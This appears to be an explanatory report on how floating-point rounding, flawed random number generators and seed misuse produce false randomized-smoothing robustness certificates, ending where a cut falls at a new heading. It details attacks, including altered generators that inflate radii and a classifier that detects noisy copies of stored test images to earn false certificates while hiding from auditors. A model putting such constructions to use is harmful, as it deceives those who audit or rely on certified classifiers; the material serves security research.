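# Floating-point and implementation errors that void robustness certificates

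## How a smoothing certificate is computed and what its proof assumes

A robustness certificate guarantees that no change to an input within a given distance will change the label a classifier gives it. A classifier is a program that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to an input such as a photograph. With an ordinary image classifier, an attacker can usually find a change to a correctly labelled photograph that is too small for a person to notice but makes the classifier return a wrong label. The changed photograph is called an adversarial example. Researchers have proposed many defences based on experiments, and stronger attacks have broken most of them. A certificate is based on a proof, so a stronger attack should not break it.

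However, the proof assumes real numbers and ideal random samples, whereas the program that issues the certificate rounds its numbers, draws its noise from a pseudo-random generator, estimates probabilities from a finite sample and relies on library code. An error at any of these points can produce a false certificate, and researchers have built classifiers for which the standard procedure issues false certificates.

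The certified radius is the L2, or Euclidean, distance up to which the guarantee holds. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each coordinate. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) uses pixel values between 0 and 1, so a radius of 1.0 covers a change to a single pixel by its full range of 255 brightness steps, or to 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each.

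Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, call a radius sound if every input within it receives the same label as the original. They distinguish the radius the mathematics would give from the radius a program computes. If the computed radius is larger, an adversarial example can lie between the two, within the certified radius.

Some certificates come from programs that bound a network's outputs, and others from limits on how fast the outputs can change (Lipschitz bounds). Randomized smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues analysed, places no conditions on the network. In 2019 it was the only certified defence that anyone had shown to work on full-size photographs from ImageNet, a standard test collection, where it certified 49% of test images with the correct label at radius 0.5.

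### The theorem

Smoothing builds a new classifier from an ordinary one, F, called the base classifier. For an input x, the smoothed classifier returns the label that F is most likely to return when Gaussian noise is added to every coordinate of x. The standard deviation of the noise, σ, is the same for every coordinate and every input, and typical values for images are 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0.

Cohen and colleagues proved the following. Suppose that F returns label A with probability at least p under noise of level σ around x, and that p is above 1/2. Then the smoothed classifier returns A for every input closer to x than

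R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, turns a probability back into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 1.16.

Every later problem can be traced to a step of this argument. Let δ be a change to x, with length ‖δ‖. We know how F behaves on noisy copies of x and want to know how it behaves on noisy copies of x + δ. If F still returns A on those with probability above 1/2, no other label can be the most likely. Since F could be any function, we consider every function that returns A with probability at least p on noisy copies of x, and find the worst case, which is the function that returns A least often on noisy copies of x + δ.

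A result from the theory of hypothesis testing, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, identifies it. At any point z, compare the density of noisy copies of x + δ with the density of noisy copies of x. For Gaussian noise the ratio of the two depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ, and it grows steadily in that direction. The worst function therefore returns A on the points where the ratio is lowest, which are all the points behind a flat boundary at right angles to δ. To give A a probability of exactly p around x, this boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p) ahead of x. Moving the centre of the noise forward by ‖δ‖ brings it that much closer to the boundary, and the probability of A falls to

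Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This exceeds 1/2 exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), which is the theorem.

F's votes on noisy copies of x are used to infer how it would vote on noisy copies of x + δ, without running it around x + δ. This inference works only because the two distributions of noisy copies overlap. In real arithmetic, noise can produce the same values from either input, and the ratio of the two densities is known exactly.

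The radius also has no guaranteed safety margin. Cohen and colleagues showed that for any change longer than R, there is some base classifier, consistent with the same probability p, whose smoothed label does change. When F is a linear classifier with two labels, the radius computed from the true probability is exactly the distance to the boundary between them. For other classifiers, the radius can be much smaller than the true distance to the boundary. Cohen and colleagues construct one whose smoothed label never changes, but for which the theorem gives a radius arbitrarily close to zero. A particular neural network falls somewhere between these cases, and the certification procedure does not determine where, so it would be unwise to count on slack in the theorem to make up for errors in the program.

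### From votes to a radius

When F is a neural network, nobody can calculate the exact probability that it returns A, so the standard procedure estimates that probability from votes. The steps below use the settings from Cohen and colleagues, which became the usual ones.

1. Make 100 noisy copies of x, run F on each, and take the most frequent label as the candidate, A.
2. Make a fresh batch of n = 100,000 noisy copies, run F on each, and count the votes for A.
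3. From the count, compute a lower confidence bound p, a value that is at most the true probability of A except with probability α = 0.001.
4. If p is above 1/2, return label A and radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

Step 2 uses a fresh batch because the bound on a label's probability assumes that the label was chosen before the votes were counted. If the same votes were used to choose the label and estimate its probability, the estimate would tend to be too high. With separate batches, if step 1 picks the wrong label, that label's true probability is at most 1/2, so the bound almost always falls below 1/2 and the program abstains.

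A more general form of the theorem also uses an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up label. The standard procedure sets that bound to 1 − p, the largest value that probability could have. Cohen and colleagues found that this reduces the certified radius only slightly, because votes that do not go to A tend to go to a single other label.

For step 3 they use the Clopper–Pearson bound. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, defines it as the lower end of the set of probabilities under which a count at least as high as the observed one would occur with probability greater than α. The case where all 100,000 votes go to A can be done by hand. If the true probability is q, the chance of a unanimous result is q¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.001 gives

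p = 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993,

and Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.81. The certified radius is 3.81σ, or 1.9 when σ is 0.5. Other counts give these results, again with n = 100,000 and α = 0.001:

| Votes for A | Lower bound p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ |
| 99,900 | 0.9987 | 3.00σ |
| 99,000 | 0.989 | 2.29σ |
| 90,000 | 0.897 | 1.26σ |
| 60,000 | 0.595 | 0.24σ |
| 50,000 | 0.495 | abstains |

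With 100,000 votes, the certified radius cannot exceed 3.81σ, even for a base classifier that returns A everywhere and whose true radius is infinite. Voráček attributes the sharp drop at the end of published robustness curves to this ceiling. The drop is visible in the results of Cohen and colleagues on CIFAR-10 (small colour images in ten classes). With σ = 0.25, the ceiling is 0.95, and they certified 25% of the images at radius 0.75 and none at radius 1.0. More votes raise the ceiling slowly. Cohen and colleagues estimated that 4σ needs about 100,000 votes, but the formula gives roughly 218,000, and a million votes reach only 4.35σ. More votes also take more computing time. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds on a graphics card to certify one ImageNet photograph.

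The failure probability α describes the procedure before the votes are sampled. With α = 0.001, there is at most one chance in a thousand, over the draws of the noise, that the program returns a label and radius that do not hold for the smoothed classifier. Certifying the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 can therefore produce up to ten false certificates on average, even if the implementation has no errors. This report calls a procedure sound if its failure probability is at most α, and it examines the errors that raise that probability above α.

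The certificate covers the ideal smoothed classifier, which takes every possible draw of noise into account. In practice, users approximate this classifier, again by counting votes. Cohen and colleagues give a separate prediction procedure that abstains when the leading label is not far enough ahead of the next. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 votes per image and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker may be able to force abstentions with a perturbation slightly smaller than the certified radius without making the certificate false.

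### Floating-point numbers

Computers store most non-integer quantities as floating-point numbers. Goldberg, in *What Every Computer Scientist Should Know About Floating-Point Arithmetic*, a classic tutorial, remarked that many people consider the subject esoteric although almost every programming language has a floating-point type. The format is scientific notation in base 2. One bit holds the sign, a group of bits holds an exponent, and the remaining bits hold a fraction, so that the value is

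± 1.fraction × 2^exponent.

The fraction of a floating-point number has 10 bits in half precision (float16), 23 in single precision (float32) and 52 in double precision (float64). Neural networks mostly run in single precision, and often in half precision for speed.

Floating-point numbers are evenly spaced between consecutive powers of two, and the spacing doubles at each power of two. In float32, the gap between neighbouring numbers is about 0.00000012 for values between 1 and 2, and about 0.00006 near 1,000. In float16, the gap between 1 and 2 is about 0.001, so only about four representable numbers fit into one brightness step of an image (1/255). Float64 is far finer, and Jin and colleagues count about 2¹⁷ values between 10 and 10 + 2⁻³². But the set of float64 values is still finite, and nearly every real number falls between them.

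For example, image software usually divides each pixel's brightness, a whole number from 0 to 255, by 255. Since 255 is odd, only the results 0 and 1 have finite binary expansions, so the program rounds almost every pixel before adding noise.

Arithmetic adds further rounding because the sum of two floating-point numbers generally has more digits than the format can hold. The computer shifts the number with the smaller exponent to match the other, adds, and rounds the result to the nearest representable number. In a tie, it picks the neighbour whose last bit is 0. The symbols ⊕ and ⊖ stand for addition and subtraction with this rounding.

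*Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) illustrates the consequences with a toy 8-bit format that has one sign bit, three exponent bits and four fraction bits. In this format, the gap between neighbouring numbers is 0.25 between 4 and 8, and 0.5 between 8 and 16. The exact sum of 6.5 and 4.75 is 11.25, which lies halfway between 11 and 11.5, and the tie rule rounds it to 11. The sum of 6.5 and 4.5 is exactly 11, so 6.5 ⊕ 4.75 = 6.5 ⊕ 4.5.

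If adding two different numbers to the same value gives the same sum, some other sums may be unreachable from that value. Voráček and Hein give the example of 2.125, which the toy format can represent. Reaching it from 6.5 requires adding −4.375, but the format has steps of 0.25 between −4 and −8, so it does not include −4.375. The nearest choices, −4.5 and −4.25, give 2 and 2.25, so no a in the format satisfies 6.5 ⊕ a = 2.125. The sum can be reached from 2, since 2 ⊕ 0.125 = 2.125.

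If an input pixel is 6.5, no noise value can produce a noisy copy with 2.125 in that position. A function that checks for such unreachable values can tell some inputs apart from their noisy copies alone. The theorem covers every function F, including this one, but its proof assumes that every value is reachable.

The order of addition can also change the result. In the same toy format, (2.375 ⊕ 3.75) ⊕ 3.25 is 9, while 2.375 ⊕ (3.75 ⊕ 3.25) is 9.5. A neural network consists largely of long sums, so its output can depend on the order in which the machine adds the terms.

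### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic computes with rounded numbers but guarantees that the true value lies between known limits. It replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit, and after each operation the machine rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up, so the guarantee holds however long the calculation is. For example, on a machine that keeps two decimal places, ordinary arithmetic stores 1/3 as 0.33, and multiplying by 3 gives 0.99, with no warning of the error. Interval arithmetic stores [0.33, 0.34], and multiplying by 3 gives [0.99, 1.02], which contains the correct answer, 1. The drawback is that intervals widen. Subtracting [0.33, 0.34] from itself gives [−0.01, 0.01], because the method does not track that both intervals stand for the same number. A program that reports the lower limit of a certified radius cannot overstate the radius through rounding.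 Jin and colleagues use the upper limit when they measure the length of a change to an input, so that any change they count as inside the radius is truly inside.

### The proof beside the program

The theorem allows F to be random but treats it as one function. The vote count is a valid sample only if the votes are independent. Voráček and Hein state explicitly that the output of F must not depend on earlier inputs or outputs. Ordinary software can accidentally violate this condition in many ways. The table compares this and the other conditions with what a typical implementation does at each step.

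| Step | What the proof assumes | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| Draw the noise | Independent samples from an exact Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ | Takes numbers from a pseudo-random generator and converts them into approximately Gaussian values with rounded formulas |
| Add it to the input | Exact sums x + ε, with every value reachable from every input | Computes x ⊕ ε, so that different noise can give the same sum and some values are unreachable |
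| Run the network | One function F, whose output on each copy is independent of earlier calls | Evaluates long rounded sums whose result can vary with the order of addition, in code that may keep information between calls |
| Collect the votes | A label and a number of votes fixed in advance, with every vote in the count | Tallies labels batch by batch, and may skip, repeat or discard some of them |
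| Compute the radius | A bound p that exceeds the true probability with probability at most α, and an exact value of σΦ⁻¹(p) | Calls library routines for p and Φ⁻¹, which return approximations that may lie above the true values |

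## Random number generators and Gaussian samplers

The proof requires independent, exactly Gaussian samples, which an ordinary program cannot draw. The program runs a pseudo-random generator, which deterministically turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence of integers with no visible pattern. Library code then converts the integers into fractions between 0 and 1, and the fractions into approximately Gaussian values.

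### From integers to Gaussian values

PCG64, the default generator in the numerical library NumPy, has a 128-bit state. At each step it multiplies the state by a constant, adds another constant and keeps the last 128 bits. To produce a 64-bit output, it combines the two halves of the state and rotates the result by an amount set by the state's top six bits. The machine learning library PyTorch uses Philox on graphics processors. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) describes Philox as a counter passed through a block cipher that its designers deliberately weakened for speed.

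Every pseudorandom generator eventually repeats its output. Certifying one ImageNet photograph with 100,000 noisy copies takes about 15 billion noise values, but a generator with a 32-bit state repeats after at most 4.3 billion. Howes and Thomas, in *Efficient Random Number Generation and Application Using CUDA*, recommend a period of at least n² for a simulation that uses n samples. For 15 billion values, that is about 2⁶⁸, far below PCG64's period of 2¹²⁸.

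To generate a random fraction, NumPy drops the lowest 11 bits of a random 64-bit integer and divides the result by 2⁵³, so every output is a multiple of 2⁻⁵³. The spacing varies between libraries. Mironov (2012), in *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy*, found multiples of 2⁻⁹⁰ in one language and of 1/(2³¹ − 1) in another.

NumPy's current sampler uses the Ziggurat method, one of two common ways to convert random bits into Gaussian samples. The method covers the bell curve with 256 layers of equal area. The lowest 8 bits of a random integer choose a layer, the next bit sets the sign, and the remaining bits set a position within the layer. If the position is certain to lie under the curve, the program returns it. Otherwise it runs a further test, and a separate routine handles the tail.

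That further work slows graphics processors down. About 2% of Ziggurat samples need it, but a graphics processor runs its threads in groups that wait for their slowest member. Howes and Thomas calculate that with 32 threads to a group, nearly half of all groups would take the slow path. They therefore recommend the Box–Muller method, which has a single path and turns two uniform numbers into two Gaussian ones:

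N₁ = √(−2 ln U₁) · cos(2πU₂)

N₂ = √(−2 ln U₁) · sin(2πU₂)

If U₁ and U₂ were ideal real numbers and the arithmetic were exact, N₁ and N₂ would be independent and exactly Gaussian.

### Where the samples depart from a Gaussian

The largest value that Box–Muller can return depends on the smallest U₁. If the program divides a 32-bit integer by 2³², the smallest U₁ above zero is 2⁻³², and the largest result is

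√(−2 ln 2⁻³²) = √(64 ln 2) ≈ 6.66.

A 32-bit Box–Muller sampler never produces a value more than 6.66 standard deviations from zero. With 53-bit fractions the limit is 8.57. A true Gaussian value falls outside the 32-bit limit with probability 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹, so the noise for one ImageNet certificate should contain such a value in roughly one run out of three.

A U₁ of 0 needs separate treatment because its logarithm is minus infinity. Howes and Thomas's printed code does not guard against this, and it would return an infinite value once or twice on average over the 7.5 billion pairs of an ImageNet certificate. *Secure Random Sampling in Differential Privacy* (Holohan and Braghin, 2021) replaces U₁ with 1 − U₁ in the formula, which is never 0 if the generator excludes 1, as generators usually do.

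Cutting off the Gaussian tail at 6.66σ has little effect by itself. With ideal Gaussian noise, the probability that the noise on at least one of a photograph's 150,528 coordinates exceeds 6.66σ in magnitude is about 0.000004, so the cutoff can overstate the probability of label A by at most about that amount. Correcting for this reduces the certified radius for a unanimous vote from 3.81σ to 3.80σ.

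The sampler's finite number of values is harder to dismiss. A base classifier could return A only on the points that the sampler can reach from x, and B everywhere else. The program would then count 100,000 votes for A. A true Gaussian sample hits a finite set of points with probability zero, so the ideal smoothed classifier would return B at x. Subtracting a small amount from p cannot correct this error, because the estimated probability of A is 1 and the true probability is 0.

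Rounding inside the transform makes the set of reachable values irregular. Mironov applied the C++ standard library's logarithm to ten neighbouring float64 numbers starting at 1/π, and some results repeated. For a run of numbers starting at 2/π, the function skipped some float64 values within its output range. Multiplying the results by a noise scale of 3 produced both repeats and gaps. Box–Muller also takes a logarithm and multiplies by σ, with a square root and a cosine in between.

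### A precedent from differential privacy

Irregularities of this kind have already broken a proved guarantee in another field, differential privacy. It protects the people whose records are in a database by adding random noise to published statistics, so that every possible output has nearly the same probability whether or not any one person's record is present. The ratio of the two probabilities may not exceed e^ε, where the publisher chooses ε, so any output that can occur with the record must also be possible without it.

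Mironov showed that the usual implementation violates this condition. It adds Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise, and computes it from the logarithm of a uniform random number. In his example, the true answer to a query is 0 or 1 and the noise has scale 3. Among the float64 numbers just above 1.5, he found one that the program can output only if the answer is 1, next to one that it can output only if the answer is 0. Either output therefore reveals the answer with certainty, however large the noise. All four general-purpose systems publicly available at the time were vulnerable, including some that blocked leaks through timing and memory.

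Gaussian samplers are also vulnerable. The formulas above give N₁² + N₂² = −2 ln U₁, so anyone who knows both outputs of a Box–Muller step can recover U₁ and U₂ and check whether the generator could have produced them. Holohan and Braghin described this attack, and Jin, McMurtry and colleagues (2021), in *Are We There Yet?*, carried out similar attacks on unmodified library code. Their attack on the Ziggurat sampler in the programming language Go relied on the fact that almost every output is an integer multiplied by one of 128 constants, all listed in the source code.

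The attacks were tested on a noisy count whose true value was 0 or 1. Against NumPy's older sampler (a relative of Box–Muller) and PyTorch's, the attacker could guess the value in 1.7% to 92.8% of cases, depending on the privacy settings, and at least 89% of the guesses were right. Against the Go sampler, the attacker could guess in at least 76% of cases and was right at least 99% of the time.

The smoothing theorem, like differential privacy, requires the noise distributions around neighbouring inputs to overlap. In some respects a base classifier is better placed than a privacy attacker to detect floating-point patterns in the noise, because it receives the whole noisy image, which has thousands of coordinates to check and normally contains both outputs of each Box–Muller pair. But someone would have to build the check into the classifier, since an ordinary trained network has no obvious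 reason to react to such patterns. Adding the noise to the input also rounds away some of the low bits the check relies on.

Voráček and Hein do not construct a false certificate from the errors of an unmodified Gaussian sampler, and nobody appears to have published one since. They consider these errors harder to exploit than the rounding that occurs when noise is added to the input, which is the source of their own false certificates. They still do not rely on library samplers, because nobody controls the samplers' rounding errors and the proof therefore does not apply to their output.

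### An altered generator

Dahiya and colleagues studied attacks that alter the noise. They used the CIFAR-10 base classifier of Cohen and colleagues, a ResNet-110 trained with σ = 0.25. They certified 500 test images, using 10,000 noisy copies of each and α = 0.001, once with proper noise and once with altered noise. They then compared the two radii for each image that got the same label in both runs.

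Their first attack replaced the Gaussian distribution entirely. With proper noise, the smoothed classifier labelled 374 of the 500 images correctly. It still got 287 of those right when the attacker made every noise value positive and 282 with Laplace noise, but only 128 with uniform noise between −0.25 and 0.25. Uniform noise inflated more radii by over half than the other two did, but a user who monitors accuracy would notice the drop at once.

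For the second attack they edited the function in NumPy's source code that returns PCG64's next 64-bit integer, and left the Ziggurat code alone. The most effective version touches one bit of the 64, the sign bit, and sets it to "positive" for some of the integers that would have given negative noise. The results depend on how often it does so:

| Negative values made positive | Images with radius inflated more than 1.5 times | Largest inflation | Bit streams passing NIST's frequency test (of 1,000) |
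|---|---|---|---|
| All | 28% | 81 times | 0 |
| Every second | 22% | 36 times | 0 |
| Every third | 14% | 27 times | 3 |
| Every fifth | 9% | 18 times | 299 |

The factor of 81 applies to an image whose proper radius was less than 0.01, since no radius can exceed 0.80 with 10,000 votes and σ = 0.25. It also comes from the crudest setting, which removes all negative noise. Dahiya and colleagues did not look for adversarial examples inside the inflated radii. They relied on Cohen and colleagues' finding that, on ImageNet, an attack succeeded 17% of the time at 1.5 times the certified radius and 53% of the time at twice the radius. The inflated certificates have no valid proof, but nobody has measured how many are false.

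The NIST suite is a set of 15 statistical tests for random bits from the US standards agency, which expects a good generator to pass each test in at least 980 of 1,000 runs. The suite missed less than the paper's abstract suggests. At the mildest setting, with streams of a million bits, the altered generator passed nine tests:

- block frequency
- longest run
- matrix rank
- spectral
- overlapping template
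- universal
- approximate entropy
- serial
- linear complexity

It clearly failed the frequency, cumulative sums and runs tests and narrowly failed the non-overlapping template test. However, NIST's minimum stream length for the first three tests is only 100 bits, and their pass rates dropped noticeably only above 100,000 bits.

The mildest setting is easier to detect in a longer sequence. It clears the sign bit in a tenth of the integers, which removes about 1,560 ones from a million bits (15,625 integers). The number of ones in a million fair bits has a standard deviation of 500, so the shortfall is about three standard deviations, enough to fail the test in most runs. In 100,000 bits, the shortfall is about one standard deviation, which is consistent with chance.

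Testing the noise values themselves works much better. At the mildest setting, about 60% of them are positive, and the Shapiro–Wilk normality test rejected a sample of 5,000 with a p-value of 0.000002. The test did not detect the mildest setting of a different alteration, which moves some values closer to zero by changing the bits that select the Ziggurat layer. That setting still inflated 7% of the radii by more than half, and one of them sixfold.

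The attacker must control the random numbers that the victim's program uses, for example by altering the library before the victim installs it, running the cloud service that supplies the noise, or interfering with the hardware. Dahiya and colleagues point to the Dual EC generator, which the US National Security Agency promoted as a standard and the company RSA made the default in its cryptography library. An attacker with this much access could usually edit the vote count or the radius formula instead. The main reason to alter the generator is that few people inspect it.

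### Seeds and stored noise

A program that misuses the seed can void the guarantee even if the generator is sound. Suppose eight processors split 100,000 noisy copies evenly but all start from the same seed, so each draws the same 12,500 copies. If every vote goes to class A, the program certifies a radius of 3.81σ, but 12,500 independent votes justify only 3.26σ.

Voráček and Hein draw one batch of noise and use it for the whole test set. With their own slower sampler, this cut the time per CIFAR-10 image from 31.7 to 9.9 seconds, and the time per ImageNet image, with 10,000 noisy copies, from 129 to 8.7 seconds. Each certificate remains valid because the batch is drawn at random, independently of the image. The expected number of false certificates among 10,000 images is also still at most ten, because expected values add even when the events are dependent.

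But when all images share one batch of noise, the failures depend on each other. There would rarely be many more than ten false certificates among the 10,000 if each image had fresh noise. Sharing a batch means that all 10,000 could in principle fail together in one run out of a thousand, and repeating the experiment with the same batch would reproduce the failure.

The guarantee breaks down if someone can choose the input after learning the noise. The failure probability α applies to an input fixed before the draw, and it measures the share of noise batches that would put the bound p above that input's true vote probability. Once the batch is fixed, the result depends only on the input, and some inputs, possibly as many as one in a thousand, get a bound that is too high. An attacker who has the batch or the seed can run the certification privately on many inputs and submit only those with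 overstated bounds. Trial and error would tend to find slight overstatements. Adjusting thousands of pixel values against the known noise could find larger ones, much as a model with many parameters overfits its training data.

Knowing the noise in advance is even more dangerous when the person who knows it also supplies the classifier. If the program adds a known list of 100,000 values to the first pixel of x, the supplier can write a base classifier that returns A when the first pixel equals one of the resulting sums and B otherwise. The program then certifies A with radius 3.81σ, although the smoothed classifier returns B at x. This attack works even if the generator and the sampler have no flaws. Research code often fixes the seed so that others can repeat the results, which is harmless among honest users. A body that certifies other people's classifiers should receive the classifier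 and the inputs first and only then draw a secret seed. Predictions need the same precaution, because an attacker who knows the noise in advance can look for a perturbation within the certified radius that changes the result of the sampled vote.

### Cryptographically secure generators

Keeping the seed secret helps only if nobody can work out the sequence another way. Holohan and Braghin note that an attacker can predict the future output of some standard generators, such as the widely used Mersenne Twister. Dahiya and colleagues appear to be mistaken in calling PCG64 cryptographically secure. PCG64 scrambles the output of a simple linear recurrence, and passing statistical tests does not show that an attacker cannot predict the result.

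A cryptographically secure generator meets a stricter condition, that no test that runs in a feasible time can tell its output from truly random bits noticeably better than by guessing. Voráček and Hein propose this condition as the reasonable substitute for true randomness, and it also protects the certificate. Suppose that for some base classifier and input the program overstated p in 1% of runs with the generator's bits, but in at most 0.1% with truly random bits. Running the program and comparing its p with the true probability would then be a feasible test that separates the two sources, which contradicts the condition. The failure probability therefore stays very close to α for every base classifier that a computer can evaluate in practice. The theorem, however, covers every function, and nobody has proved that practical generators are secure.

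The protection covers only the random bits. It does not remove the rounding in Ziggurat or Box–Muller, which Voráček and Hein avoid by sampling rounded noise directly from random integers, and it fails if the seed leaks. Dahiya and colleagues also object that the kind of generator a cautious cryptographic application builds for itself is too slow for most machine learning, at an estimated several thousand instructions per value. Storing one batch of noise for the whole test set weakens this objection, because the program draws the noise only once, but the batch must stay secret until every input is fixed. In their own experiments, Voráček and Hein did not take this step and assumed that PyTorch's ordinary integer generator returns independent samples.

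## How rounding the noisy input produces false certificates

Even with a perfect noise generator, a certificate can be wrong because floating-point addition rounds the sum of the input and the noise. Voráček and Hein (ICLR 2023) demonstrated this with a one-line base classifier for which the standard procedure certifies a radius that contains a point with the opposite label. They then built an image classifier for which the procedure certifies 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at radius 3, although each image has an adversarial example less than 1 away.

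### A test for reachable values

The one-line base classifier takes a single number x and returns the label 1 or 0:

F_a(x) = [(x ⊖ a) ⊕ a = x].

The square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside them is true and 0 if it is false. The number a is a constant in the classifier's code. In real arithmetic, subtracting a and adding it back leaves x unchanged, so F_a would return 1 everywhere. In floating-point arithmetic, the subtraction can round away the last bits of x, and adding a back does not restore them.

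An example in the toy 8-bit format uses a = 6.5. For x = 2, the difference x − a is −4.5, which the format can represent. Adding 6.5 gives 2 again, so the label is 1. For x = 2.125, the exact difference is −4.375, halfway between two neighbouring numbers in the format. The tie rule rounds it to −4.5, and adding 6.5 gives 2 instead of 2.125, so the label is 0. Both labels are correct because adding noise to 6.5 can produce 2 but never 2.125.

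F_a separates reachable from unreachable values in this way for nearly every number. If it returns 1, x is certainly reachable from a, because adding the noise value x ⊖ a to a gives x. Conversely, suppose that x is a noisy copy of a, so that x = a ⊕ n for some noise value n. John Reiser and Donald Knuth proved in 1975 that subtracting a from such a sum and adding it back returns the same sum, with rare exceptions. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics*, the workshop version of their paper, report exceptions in roughly one in 100 million random trials. F_a therefore returns 1 on practically every noisy copy of a.

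An exact test is also possible, but Voráček and Hein preferred this one because it needs only a subtraction, an addition and a comparison. They took its simplicity as a hint that ordinary networks might show the same effect.

### The certificate at 210/255

Their program runs the standard procedure on F_a with a = 210/255, a fairly bright pixel value, and σ = 0.5. It draws 100,000 noise values in float64, adds each to 210/255 and counts the votes. All 100,000 votes go to label 1.

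To keep the code short, the program takes its lower confidence bound from Hoeffding's inequality, which is simpler and looser than the Clopper–Pearson bound. It subtracts √(ln(1/α)/(2n)) from the observed share of votes. With n = 100,000 and α = 0.001 that is 0.0059, so

p = 0.9941 and R = 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.9941) ≈ 1.26.

The Clopper–Pearson bound would give a radius of 1.9.

The program then adds the same noise values to 0 and counts again. Only 46% of the votes go to label 1, so the smoothed classifier returns label 0. The input 0 is only 0.82 from 210/255, well inside either radius, so the certificate is false.

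Sampling error cannot explain the 46%. With 100,000 votes, the standard error is about 0.16 percentage points, so the result is about 25 standard errors below one half. Given a vote probability of 0.9941 at 210/255, the theorem guarantees a probability of at least 81% at a distance of 0.82.

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a certified radius of 1.26 would mean that every possible pixel value gets label 1. Voráček and Hein found the same contradiction when they certified the point 200/255 and kept a at 210/255, so the input does not have to equal the constant a in the classifier.

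### From one pixel to a test set

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, one for each of three colours at 32 × 32 positions. The simplest extension applies F_a to one of these numbers and ignores the rest. The procedure then certifies label 1 with radius 1.26 for any image in which that number is 210/255, and any image in which it is 0 gets label 0.

A stronger version, G_a, stores a whole image a. It tests each of the 3,072 input numbers against the matching number in a and returns 1 only if all of them pass. Noisy copies of a almost always pass, so with σ = 1 and 100,000 votes, the procedure certifies a radius of 3.81, the maximum possible with that many votes. For the vast majority of other images, fewer than half of the noisy copies pass.

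Voráček and Hein raised the brightness of every image in the CIFAR-10 test set by one step, 1/255, at 512 random positions. Each changed image is √512/255, or about 0.09, from the original. G_a returned 1 on at most 20% of the noisy copies of each changed image. These images are therefore adversarial examples, and the certified radius is about 43 times their distance from the originals. A pass rate of 99.7% per position, multiplied over 512 positions, brings the total down to about 20%.

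G_a recognises one image. To cover a whole test set, they define H_A, which returns 1 if G_a returns 1 for any image a in the set A. They note that a standard network with only linear layers and ReLU units (which replace negative numbers by zero) can compute H_A, so a reviewer who checked only the architecture type would find nothing unusual.

H_A still gives every stored image the same label. To get a classifier that looks accurate, Voráček and Hein split CIFAR-10 into two classes, with the first five of its ten categories as class 0 and the other five as class 1. They store 500 test images of each class and define a base classifier M with three rules, which apply in this order:

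1. If the input passes as a noisy copy of a stored class 1 image, return 1.
2. If it passes as a noisy copy of a stored class 0 image, return 0.
3. Otherwise, return 1 if the first pixel value is above 127/255, and 0 if it is not.

Their Proposition 4.1 states that with σ = 1 and α = 0.001, the standard procedure certifies the correct label at radius 3 for all 1,000 images, even though each image has an adversarial example within distance 1.

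One pattern of changes works for every image. It lowers every pixel value except the first by 1/255, so the classifier no longer matches the noisy copies to any stored image and applies its third rule. It also moves the first pixel value by 240/255, upwards for class 0 and downwards for class 1, which puts it on the wrong side of the threshold whatever its original value. The whole change has length √(240² + 3,071)/255, or about 0.97.

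The pattern pushes many values outside the range from 0 to 1, so a camera usually couldn't produce the resulting image. The certificate is still false, because the theorem covers every point within the radius. A change that stays within the range would probably also work, since the first pixel value only has to cross the middle.

Voráček and Hein established the proposition by running a program. Certifying a radius of 3 with σ = 1 requires 99,900 votes out of 100,000. They estimate that the full check takes about a day on a 64-core machine, and they consider 100 noisy copies per image enough for a demonstration. A hundred unanimous votes would certify a radius of only 1.5σ, so a radius of 3 needs either the full run or an argument about how often the test fails. The failure rate in the workshop paper supports such an argument. At one failure in 100 million additions, an image with 3,072 numbers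 would lose about three votes in 100,000, far fewer than the 100 it can lose and still be certified. The workshop paper made the claim for all 10,000 test images, and the conference paper reduced this to 1,000 to save time.

### Hiding the construction in an ordinary classifier

M is useless on new photographs because it labels them by a single pixel. Voráček and Hein sketch how a dishonest supplier could get around this, and compare it to the diesel scandal, in which car manufacturers detected the laboratory test to fake lower emissions. Let m(x) be the share of noisy copies of x that M labels 1. On the stored images, m(x) is close to 0 or 1. On other images the third rule decides, and because the noise on one pixel is large, m(x) stays between roughly 0.3 and 0.7. The supplier's product uses M when m(x) is below 0.1 or above 0.9, and a normal neural network otherwise. The product would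 then have M's certificates on the test set and the network's accuracy on other images.

This sketch cannot yet serve as a base classifier, because estimating m(x) takes many votes and a base classifier receives only one noisy copy at a time. The supplier can avoid estimating m(x) by replacing the third rule of M with the neural network. The resulting base classifier checks each noisy copy against the stored images and runs the network if none matches. An auditor who tested it on new photographs would find that it behaves like an ordinary model.

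The supplier needs only the test images in advance, perhaps because they are a public benchmark or because someone leaked them. The supplier does not need the seed or the noise, so drawing a secret seed after receiving the classifier gives no protection here. Taking more votes does not help either, because every additional noisy copy of a stored image also passes the test and the certified radius rises.

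### Why the order of rounding matters

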